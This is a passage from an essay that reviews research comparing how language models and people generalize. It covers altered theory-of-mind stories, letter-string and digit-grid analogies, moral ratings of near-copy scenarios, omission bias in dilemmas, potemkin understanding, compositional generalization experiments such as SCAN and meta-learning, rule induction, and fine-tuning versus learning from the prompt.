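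Ullman argues that one failure on an altered story can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it has memorized a table rather than give it a grade of 99%. This is a good argument about whether the model has a general method. To compare the model with people, Ullman relied on research showing that even young children understand the principles behind the stories, and did not test people on the altered versions.

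That is probably safe for a transparent bag, but people do not always reason well about beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests the ability to give others particular beliefs through planning and action. GPT-5's success rate on the false-belief tasks was about 25 percentage points higher than people's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 7 points lower.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the stories a little at a time to find out why models failed with transparent containers. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. This suggests that they lack a specific subskill, and that they might still reason correctly about Sam's beliefs if told what Sam had noticed.

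*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) accepts that altered stories can test more than theory of mind, and so can understate a model's ability. It also warns that contamination can overstate that ability, and that a model can match people's answers without computing them as people do. To test whether an animal recognizes itself, psychologists sometimes put a red dot on its forehead and check whether it touches the dot after looking in a mirror. An engineer could build a robot that passes without recognizing itself, by making it raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Altered tasks are useful because they can reveal this. If the dot were on the robot's elbow, for example, the robot would still reach for its forehead.

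By January 2026, models that reason before answering could handle many of the alterations that GPT-3.5 had failed. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, because the originals might have been in newer models' training data. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on 14 items. On ten, the models earned most of the marks. Claude earned all of them when it could reason first, and 70% with its reasoning switched off.

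Every model scored zero on the other four items, except that GPT-5 got half marks on two of them. In these stories, somebody moves an object while a character is out but leaves it in plain view. For example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude predicted that Adu would look for the flower on the chest, and in its reasoning it described the story as "a classic false belief task."

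De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the scene, which would be another missing subskill. Memorized answers would explain Claude's remark at least as well, because in the classic task the object is hidden and the character does look in the old place. Asking Claude whether Adu can see the flower from the door could help decide between these explanations. If Claude says yes and still predicts that Adu will go to the chest, the problem isn't picturing the room. Testing people on these stories would also help, because a few might agree with Claude that Adu would check the chest first.

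Sometimes a model does better than people because it lacks one of their biases. People who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed character will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared OpenAI models with data on people from a 2007 study. GPT-5 was more accurate than people and didn't show this bias. It gave a probability of about 100% to the place where the character should look, whether or not the story revealed where the object really was. The older GPT-4o gave that place only 43% when the story didn't reveal the object's real location and about 77% when it did, the reverse of the human bias.

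### The dispute over letter-string analogies

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave several kinds of analogy problem to GPT-3 and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One kind was a letter puzzle, such as how i j k l should change if a b c d changes to a b c e. Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of letter puzzle. The psychologists concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without any training for these problems.

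Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the models' ability to solve letter-string analogies depended on the ordinary alphabet. They shuffled some of the letters and printed the new order above each puzzle. If e and m trade places, for example, the letter after l is e. So if a b c changes to a b d, then j k l should change to j k e. In other puzzles, they replaced the letters with symbols.

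They gave the same problems to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, with similar scores in each. GPT-4 averaged 45%, and the models' scores fell much further than people's when the alphabet was unfamiliar, especially when it used symbols. People's accuracy also fell substantially when a puzzle combined symbols with one other complication, such as a reversed string. On the hardest letter puzzles, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%, and shuffling the alphabet made little difference to either score.

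A second task gave a clearer contrast. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented grids of digits in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in the missing cell, always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 had done better than people on the familiar version, but the change lowered its accuracy by about 39 points relative to theirs. When Lewis and Mitchell kept the blank at the bottom right and replaced the digits with symbols, neither people nor models did much worse, so unfamiliar material is not always a problem for a model. Perhaps the blank's position mattered because a model trained to continue text is better at supplying whatever comes last.

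In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the failures with shuffled alphabets came from trouble with counting. They said that a model has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet to solve such a puzzle, and that language models are known to count badly. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to number the letters and did about as well as people, whereas GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

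Webb and colleagues also found some similarities between GPT-4's mistakes and people's. People and plain GPT-4 both had more trouble when the rule skipped a letter. About 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people don't write code to count the letters in a list, so the result is better evidence that GPT-4 could find the right answers than that it found them the way people do.

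Lewis and Mitchell reply that the puzzles don't require counting. A solver only has to see which letter comes after p, not know that p is the 21st letter of a shuffled alphabet. When asked for the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, GPT-4 was always right, and it was almost always right about the previous one. This is a strong reply, though a model might get a step right by itself and still get it wrong in the middle of a puzzle.

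The two versions of GPT-4 also received different instructions. Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, but they gave the version with code no such instruction, and it usually reasoned at length before answering. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from the extra reasoning rather than from better counting. A test to separate these effects would have both versions reason at length and give only one of them access to code.

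### Children, adults and models

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from 2024 with 62 adults and with 42 children aged seven to nine, who were still learning to solve analogies. Each person and model attempted five puzzles in the ordinary Latin alphabet, then matching puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an invented sequence of keyboard symbols. The researchers told the children that the new characters were secret code letters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

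| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children on puzzles in the familiar alphabet but 19 points lower on those with symbols. Predicting who would do better with symbols from the familiar puzzles would therefore have given the wrong answer. This comparison is stronger evidence than a drop in the models' scores alone, because the children faced the same change and didn't get worse.

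The models had to answer in at most 10 tokens (word fragments), too few to work anything out in writing. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, particularly with the symbols. So the results are good evidence about quick answers from 2024 models, but weak evidence about newer models that reason before answering.

Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether the models could find neighboring characters, by showing them each alphabet and asking which character came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, so trouble with this skill can't explain why its analogies got worse. Llama did well with Latin and Greek but badly with the symbols, just as it did on the analogies, so trouble with this skill could explain much of its drop. Similar drops can therefore have different causes in different models.

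A simpler check used the original puzzle format with one rule at a time. The models could repeat a character in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing its order. With the symbols, they all had trouble stepping backward or skipping ahead by one. Stevenson and colleagues think this makes sense for systems trained to predict what comes next. The children also found these steps harder than others, but they did about equally well in every alphabet.

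The models also made different mistakes from people, even where the scores were close, as GPT-4o's and the children's were in Greek. If a b changes to a c, most people would change g h to g i, but a literal-minded solver might copy the c and answer g c. Depending on the model, between 5% and 21% of answers were literal in this way, while children and adults almost never gave such answers. The children's wrong answers were usually further from the expected answer than the models' were. On a puzzle whose answer was l l n n, three children wrote m m, while GPT-4o wrote l m m n in six of its runs.

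## Whether moral judgments follow meaning or wording

Letter puzzles usually have a best answer, but the only standard for whether a model's moral ratings are humanlike is how people rate the same actions. Moral ratings are also useful for testing Schröder and colleagues' prediction that models generalize to similar wording rather than similar meaning, because changing one word can turn a good deed into a bad one.

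### A correlation of .95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios with people's average ratings. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. After the model saw 16 rated examples, its ratings correlated with people's at .95. The group also checked for leaked test items, in case the model had memorized the scenarios.

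Dillion and colleagues called the finding "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral ratings might be easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features that are plain in the text, such as whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage and hurt a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse when intuitions conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model didn't, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

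A model's moral ratings can correlate very highly with people's and still differ greatly from them. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues gave 60 scenarios to 940 people and two OpenAI models, including the version of GPT-3.5 used in the earlier study. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings again correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60 scenarios. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

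### Thirty reworded actions

Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the 464 scenarios and wrote a near-copy of each that used similar words but meant something different. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the near-copies from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times, after seeing some rated examples. The instructions for both people and models said that some actions would seem bizarre and that the odd words were not errors.

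In one original scenario, someone campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated this 2.60 on average, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated it 3.86. The near-copy changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully." People's average rating fell to −1.35, while the model's fell only to 3.81.

The model did better on a scenario about a man who sets traps in his neighborhood. When his victims changed from stray cats to rats, people's average rating rose from −2.78 to 1.24 and GPT-4o mini's rose from −3.96 to −1.59. The model still rated the rat traps as unethical, but clearly less so than the cat traps.

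| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, near-copies | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

The correlations on the originals are less impressive than they look, because people's average ratings of these 30 actions all lie well toward one end of the scale or the other. A crude rule that gave every good action one score and every bad action another would also correlate with them at .99. If that rule gave each near-copy the same score as its original, it would correlate with people's ratings of the near-copies at .52, and GPT-4o mini's correlation was .53. None of GPT-4o mini's ratings changed sign after the rewording, whereas people's average ratings changed sign for eight actions.

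### Did the models miss the meaning?

Many of the near-copies are strange. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens, and in another, someone closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. A model might reasonably treat such a sentence as a garbled version of the ordinary one, despite the warning. But GPT-4o mini also failed on near-copies that describe ordinary behavior. When a story was changed so that someone who found an expensive briefcase looked for its key instead of its owner, people's average rating fell from 3.36 to −0.47, while the model's rose slightly, from 3.64 to 3.74. The model also rated someone who ran a marathon to win at −3.90, about the same as someone who won by taking a shortcut.

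People also disagreed more about the near-copies. The standard deviation of their ratings, averaged over the 30 items, rose from about 1.6 points to 2.2. Ratings varied most for releasing the rightfully convicted prisoners, so some people presumably agreed with GPT-4o mini. The averages are still reliable, because with nearly 190 people in each group a typical average is uncertain by only about 0.16 points. But they represent individual people's answers less well for these items.

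People didn't always follow the meaning closely either. They rated driving one second out of your way to pick up a friend (3.01) almost as highly as driving an hour out of your way (3.14). They still gave −1.87 to leaving children alone in a car on a hot day for two seconds. Perhaps they, like the models, were responding to the general kind of action, though much less often.

The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the two GPT models. In one of their main comparisons, Schröder and colleagues measured how closely scores for the near-copies tracked scores for the originals. The correlation was .54 for people, .89 for GPT-3.5, .99 for GPT-4o mini, .80 for Llama and .83 for Centaur. After correction for the number of tests, the correlations for Llama and Centaur did not differ significantly from the correlation for people. Both models still agreed with people significantly less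 on the near-copies than on the originals.

So the conclusion that models generalize by text and not by meaning is too strong. We wouldn't expect a model that went by the text alone to treat cats and rats so differently while treating an owner and a key the same. Schröder and colleagues also tested only half of the claim, because they didn't rewrite scenarios in quite different words with the same meaning. If wording is what counts, such rewrites should change a model's ratings a lot. Their results better support the more modest conclusion that these models often gave too little weight to a word that greatly changed people's judgments.

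These models are also old or small, and none was built to reason at length before answering. There seems to be no published rerun of the 30 items on a 2026 model. Newer models could well do better, as they have on altered theory-of-mind stories. But *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) suggests that matching verdicts can still hide differences. It compared people with five models and found broadly similar results for some of the overall judgments, but the models rated disclosing something as kinder and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, ratings of how competitive someone's motives were were less closely related to ratings of that person's moral character than they were in people.

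This matters in practice because researchers commonly check a model against people on some questions, then trust it on related ones for which they have no human answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses this practice as "validate-then-simulate" and argues that such a check can't rule out systematic errors on the new questions. It cites a study by Cui and colleagues of 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also, depending on the model, produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. In those cases, the models reacted to differences that hadn't measurably affected people, which is the opposite of GPT-4o mini's mistake with the prisoners.

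### When only the question changes

Moral dilemmas are a clearer example of models reacting to something that shouldn't matter. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a dilemma set the greater good against a moral rule, the models usually favored doing nothing, and did so more than people did. Omission bias is psychologists' term for preferring harm through inaction to equal harm through action.

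A second experiment, with 490 people, found the same bias and another one. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no," so rephrasing the question could change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. People did not show this tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models, but not people, also showed both biases on more naturalistic dilemmas.

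Of these two biases, the preference for "no" is better evidence that wording affects models in a way that it doesn't affect people. Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die, so a model that treats action and inaction differently may be responding to a moral distinction rather than to wording. But hardly anyone thinks that the right thing to do depends on whether the question calls for a yes or a no.

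In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias by asking about each dilemma twice, with the default reversed the second time. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend who knows how to put it down is waiting for your word, and you are asked whether you will tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and you are asked whether you will stop them. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer yes and then no, and someone who doesn't should answer no and then yes. Lee and colleagues counted two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

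Larger models were less biased than smaller ones in the same family. On 218 dilemmas, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered no twice 49.1% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The rate also fell with size in Gemma 3, from 55.0% to 29.8%, and in Qwen 3.5, from 27.4% to 16.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6.3%, but was often inconsistent in the other direction, answering yes twice in 22.7% of cases. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average but increased action bias. Asking them to argue against their first answer increased omission bias.

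These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full set. The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no," since "no" means doing nothing in both versions. Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where doing nothing means answering yes, would separate the two preferences.

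### Tests of moral competence

A good test would check that a model's moral judgment changes when morally relevant details change and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed tests of this kind in *Nature* in 2026, and one of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the proposal to his university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026). The group distinguishes moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them based on morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people rely on it.

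Models have been trained on most of the moral test questions that experts have published, along with the commentary on them, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difficulty the "facsimile problem." The *Nature* group therefore wants new questions, designed so that a model can't infer which answer the questioner hopes for.

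The group also wants testers to vary each question systematically, changing both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should vary the format as well, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a brief open response instead of a multiple-choice one. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) also cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear-cut cases.

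Irrelevant moods sway people too, so a model that ignored them completely would be more competent than people but less humanlike. The group also acknowledges that moral norms vary between cultures, so some changes are relevant in one culture but not in another.

Most scenarios also make the task easier for a model by including little besides the relevant facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize existing tests for this and for rarely checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. Someone handling a real complaint at work has to pick the relevant facts out of a long email thread, and may have to ask what happened before the thread began.

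Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about what models know. Philosophers had written checklists of the considerations that a good analysis of various dilemmas should cover. On 100 of these dilemmas, essays by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 70% against the checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists instead, the results captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of what was in the philosophers' lists.

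This is good evidence that models can identify what is morally relevant when asked to. But Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured 81.2% with its checklists and scored only 54.4% on its essays. Listing considerations may therefore be much easier than using them well, and Zhu and Lazar agree that these are different tasks.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied the gap between stating a concept and using it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

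Their explanation starts with why exams work for people. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. Let $f^*$ be the correct understanding of a concept, $f$ the model's, and $S$ a set of questions that only a person with the correct understanding would get entirely right. A model has potemkin understanding if

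$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in } S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

A short exam is therefore a valid test of a model's understanding only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had the definition right, they still misclassified about 28% of examples, where random guessing would misclassify 50%. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, did no better overall than the others.

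The main weakness is that the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They point to mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme is a convincing example. But one task was to spot psychological biases in Reddit posts, and plenty of students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it there. A definition alone may also be too easy a test, but when the researchers also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, its later answers improved only modestly.

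In a further test, models produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged separately whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Carlsmith's comparison of honesty with schmonesty assumes that an AI has one stable concept, even if it is a strange one. GPT-4o's contradictions suggest that a model may instead apply different versions of a concept in different tasks.

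None of these concepts was moral, but the same method would help explain the ratings in the prisoner example. Testers could ask GPT-4o mini whether rightfully convicted prisoners are guilty, and whether it is good to campaign for the release of guilty people. If it answered that the prisoners are guilty and that such a campaign is not good, but still rated the campaign at 3.81, it would understand "rightfully" and fail to apply it. If it answered that the prisoners are innocent, it would have misread the sentence.

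## Learning new rules and combining them: people and networks compared

GPT-4o mini may have handled "rightfully" and "convicted" correctly on their own but gone wrong in combining them. Ordinary English is a poor test of this because nobody knows which combinations were in a model's training data, so researchers invent words. Someone who knows "twice" and learns that "dax" means to hop on one foot can follow the instruction "dax twice" without having heard it before. This ability to use known parts and rules correctly in new combinations is called compositional generalization.

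You can teach a model a new word by explaining it in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights (its internal numbers) unchanged, or by training the model on examples, which changes them. The same model may do well with one method and badly with the other.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that people who have one ability also have closely related ones. For example, anyone who understands "run," "jump" and "run twice" also understands "jump twice," which suggests that people apply general rules to symbols. Neural networks learn associations, so one might learn "run twice" and still fail on "jump twice." Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks were not plausible models of the mind. They accepted that a network could carry out symbolic rules, but in that case the rules would explain the behavior and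 the network would only implement them. Critics replied that people are less rule-like than this, or that better networks could be more systematic.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the networks of their day with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. A network had to translate each command, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice," into a series of steps. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% right. When the training commands included "jump" only by itself, but other verbs in combinations such as "run twice" and "walk twice," the best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. On commands that required more steps than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

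One network got about 90% of new commands containing "turn left" right, but it made mistakes that are hard to imagine a person making. For example, it could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left." More training examples helped only gradually. After training on 8 commands that combined "jump" with other words, a network got 38.3% of the rest right, and after 32 it got 88.4%.

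These networks were small, predate today's language models and were trained only on SCAN. The results still show how much the choice of test matters, because the same kind of network could succeed or fail almost completely depending on which commands the researchers held back from training. Lake and Baroni also hadn't tested people, and only suspected that people would find "jump twice" easy.

### Practice on 100,000 small languages

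They filled that gap six years later. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught 25 people an invented language whose sentences stand for rows of colored circles. It had four color words and three words that worked like "twice":

| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | Red, green, blue | dax = red |
| fep | Repeats the color before it three times | dax fep = red red red |
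| blicket | Puts the second color between two copies of the first | wif blicket dax = green red green |
| kiki | Swaps what comes before it with what comes after | dax kiki lug = blue red |

People saw 14 examples without explanations, then had to translate 10 new sentences into colors. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug," for instance, "wif blicket dax" means green red green, "lug" means blue, and "kiki" moves the blue to the front, so the answer is blue green red green.

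People got the whole row right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when it was longer than any row in the examples. The examples stayed on the screen, and the figures exclude five people who failed attention checks. People were good at the task but well short of perfect, even in these favorable conditions.

In about a quarter of their mistakes, people translated each word as a single circle, as if "fep" were another color. With "kiki," they sometimes kept the colors in the order of the words and answered red blue for "dax kiki lug." Another 29 people guessed what sentences in such a language might mean without seeing any examples. Most of them showed both habits and also gave different sentences different meanings.

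Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, on 100,000 practice problems. Each problem had its own randomly generated language, so "dax" might be a color in one and a rule in the next. Because memorizing word meanings didn't help, the network had to become good at working out a language from the examples in its input, which is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Lake and Baroni froze the network's weights after training, so it learned the test language entirely from its prompt.

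They also wanted it to make the kinds of mistakes people make. For about 20% of the practice questions, they trained it to give an answer produced by translating each word into one circle or by applying rules whose inputs might be swapped. The table compares people with the most accurate of ten training runs.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
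| Share of errors with one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of "kiki" errors that kept the word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network also tended to have trouble with the same sentences as people, with a correlation of .79 across the 10 sentences. But the close match in overall accuracy is unsurprising, since Lake and Baroni chose the proportion of wrong answers in training to resemble people's. The network's mix of errors matched people's less well. When the network always gave its most probable answer, instead of sampling from its possible answers, it made no mistakes. A version trained only on correct answers was clearly worse at predicting people's responses.

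This result is good evidence against the claim that an ordinary network can't combine words systematically. It is much weaker evidence that networks generalize like people by default, because this network's training was designed to produce both its skill and its humanlike mistakes.

### Outside the practice problems

The network did learn more than a list of practiced rules. When Lake and Baroni tested it on 26 rules that appeared in none of its practice languages, it got over 99% of the answers right. After similar training on SCAN, with word meanings shuffled between problems, a network had an error rate of 0.22% on the "jump" test, compared with 99.27% for the same type of network trained in the usual way.

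But the network got every SCAN command wrong when the answer was longer than any it had practiced on. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test, COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new problem resembles the practice problems as a whole, even if the particular sentences are new.

The network's likeness to people had the same limit. In a supplementary experiment, Lake and Baroni asked 22 people questions such as what "zup" means if "dax" means a red circle. People usually chose something other than a red circle, but less often if they had seen other words share a meaning or had many unused colors to choose from. They gave the new word a new meaning 68.2% of the time, while the network did so 98.0% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the network had no way to take the number of available colors into account,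 but it was shown the words that shared a meaning, and they had almost no effect on its answers. When Lake and Baroni trained a version on people's answers to these questions, it gave the new word a new meaning 68.6% of the time.

They also gave GPT-4 the original colored-circle task in a prompt, without any special training. It got 58% right when the examples ran from short to long, and 14% when they came in random order. GPT-4 is now very old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

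### Finding a rule from examples in the prompt

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared language models with people on 112 logical rules. In an earlier experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, people guessed which shapes in each small group were "wudsy," then saw the right answers. "Wudsy" might mean "blue or small," or it might depend on the rest of the group, as in "the only blue object." Loo and colleagues described the shapes to the models in words and included all the earlier groups and answers in the prompt.

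By the last quarter of the task, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time on rules about an object's own features, compared with 93.2% for people. On rules that also depended on the other objects, GPT-4 scored 73.7% and people 79.2%. Gemma 7B, a much smaller Google model, was close to people on both, with 96.9% and 78.4%.

Two learners can get similar scores while using different rules. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule before answering, its answers matched the stated rule about 96% of the time. But its final rules never mentioned the other objects in the group. When the correct rule was "the only blue object," GPT-4 proposed "small blue (rectangle or triangle)," which fitted 82% of the labels it had seen. That rule would wrongly exclude a large circle that was the only blue object in its group.

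We can't conclude that GPT-4 reasoned differently from people here, because nobody has comparable data on the rules people had in mind. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also rely on a mix of features, since people wouldn't expect one shape's label to depend on its neighbors.

A clearer difference appears in the number game, where people see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. There are no right answers, so the game measures how closely a model's judgments match people's. In an example from *CogGym* (2026), the numbers were 15, 39 and 35, and only 2 of 11 people said that 41 belonged with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said it did in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd.

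People's answer makes sense if they consider several explanations at once. A standard model of the game uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the examples are random picks from the set:

$$P(h \mid X) \propto \frac{P(h)}{|h|^{n}}$$

Here $h$ is a possible explanation, $P(h)$ is how plausible it seemed beforehand, $|h|$ is how many numbers fit it, and $n$ is how many examples $X$ contains. Between 1 and 100, there are 50 odd numbers and 25 numbers from 15 to 39. Suppose these are the only two explanations and "odd numbers" seemed twice as plausible beforehand. Three examples favor the smaller set by a factor of 2³ = 8, so "from 15 to 39" becomes four times as likely as "odd numbers." The chance that 41 belongs is then 20%. The language models seem to have used the first simple rule that fit.

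*CogGym* chose this example because the models disagreed so strongly with people, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini more broadly, using 255 sets of numbers. They differed most when given only one example. Given only the number 10, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that fitted a rule, while o1-mini accepted few numbers other than 10 itself. With four examples, o1-mini's answers matched the Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did.

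Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini behaved most like a learner that picks whichever explanation makes the examples most probable, however implausible that explanation seemed beforehand. That would account for its caution, because the explanation "only 10" makes an example of 10 certain. They also estimated how strongly people and o1-mini preferred rules to nearness, on a scale from 0 to 1. People scored 0.9 and o1-mini scored 1, a much less striking difference than the one with single examples.

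### Learning by changing the weights

In all these comparisons, the language models learned from the prompt. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, compared people with both kinds of learning in language models, using the same material. They invented rankings of five famous Americans by how well they play chess, and taught these rankings through true-or-false statements about neighbors in the ranking. If Lincoln came just above Presley, a learner might see "Lincoln is better than Presley" many times, but never a sentence with Presley's name first. The test included reversed sentences, such as "Presley is worse than Lincoln," and comparisons between people further apart in the ranking.

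Han and McClelland further trained, or fine-tuned, three open models of about 70 billion parameters each on these sentences. Every model learned the training sentences perfectly but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. Across the whole test, the fine-tuned models averaged 79% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley and 73% when it put Presley above Einstein. People averaged 90% and 86%.

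The same models did better when the sentences were in their prompts. They passed 90% accuracy on the training sentences within two repetitions, compared with about ten for people and 35 for fine-tuning. But they did worse than people overall, and putting Presley above Einstein clearly hurt their performance on some comparisons.

Many people had combined the separate sentences into a whole ranking, which the models hadn't done. Of the 54 people whose results counted, 37 said they had the whole ranking in mind during the test, and people who used a ranking scored about 10 percentage points higher than those who didn't. Llama 3.1 70B answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put the finished ranking in the prompt, so it could use a ranking but hadn't made one from the separate sentences.

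The comparison leaves out 18 people who didn't learn the training sentences well enough. Ten short sentences are also an unusually narrow training set for fine-tuning, and the models are from 2024. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will infer from its training whatever it can infer from its prompt. This matters for safety because developers train models to behave well mainly by changing their weights.

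Fine-tuning a model on people's answers can make it answer much more like them. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's guesses about which shapes were wudsy. On new groups of shapes, the model then accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, including many of their temporary setbacks when a promising rule turned out to be wrong. When trained on the correct answers instead, the model was accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation.

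Loo and colleagues also tested the model on 20 rules left out of the fine-tuning, and it predicted people's answers about as well as if it had trained on them. But these rules mostly recombined familiar parts. For example, the model had already trained on "circle or blue, but not both" when it was tested on "circle or not blue, but not both." They then tested two rules about which color was in the majority or the minority, an idea that appeared in none of the other rules, and the fine-tuned model behaved almost exactly as it had before fine-tuning. As with Lake and Baroni's network, the model's likeness to people extended to new combinations of familiar parts but not to a new kind of part.

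### When models need a meaning

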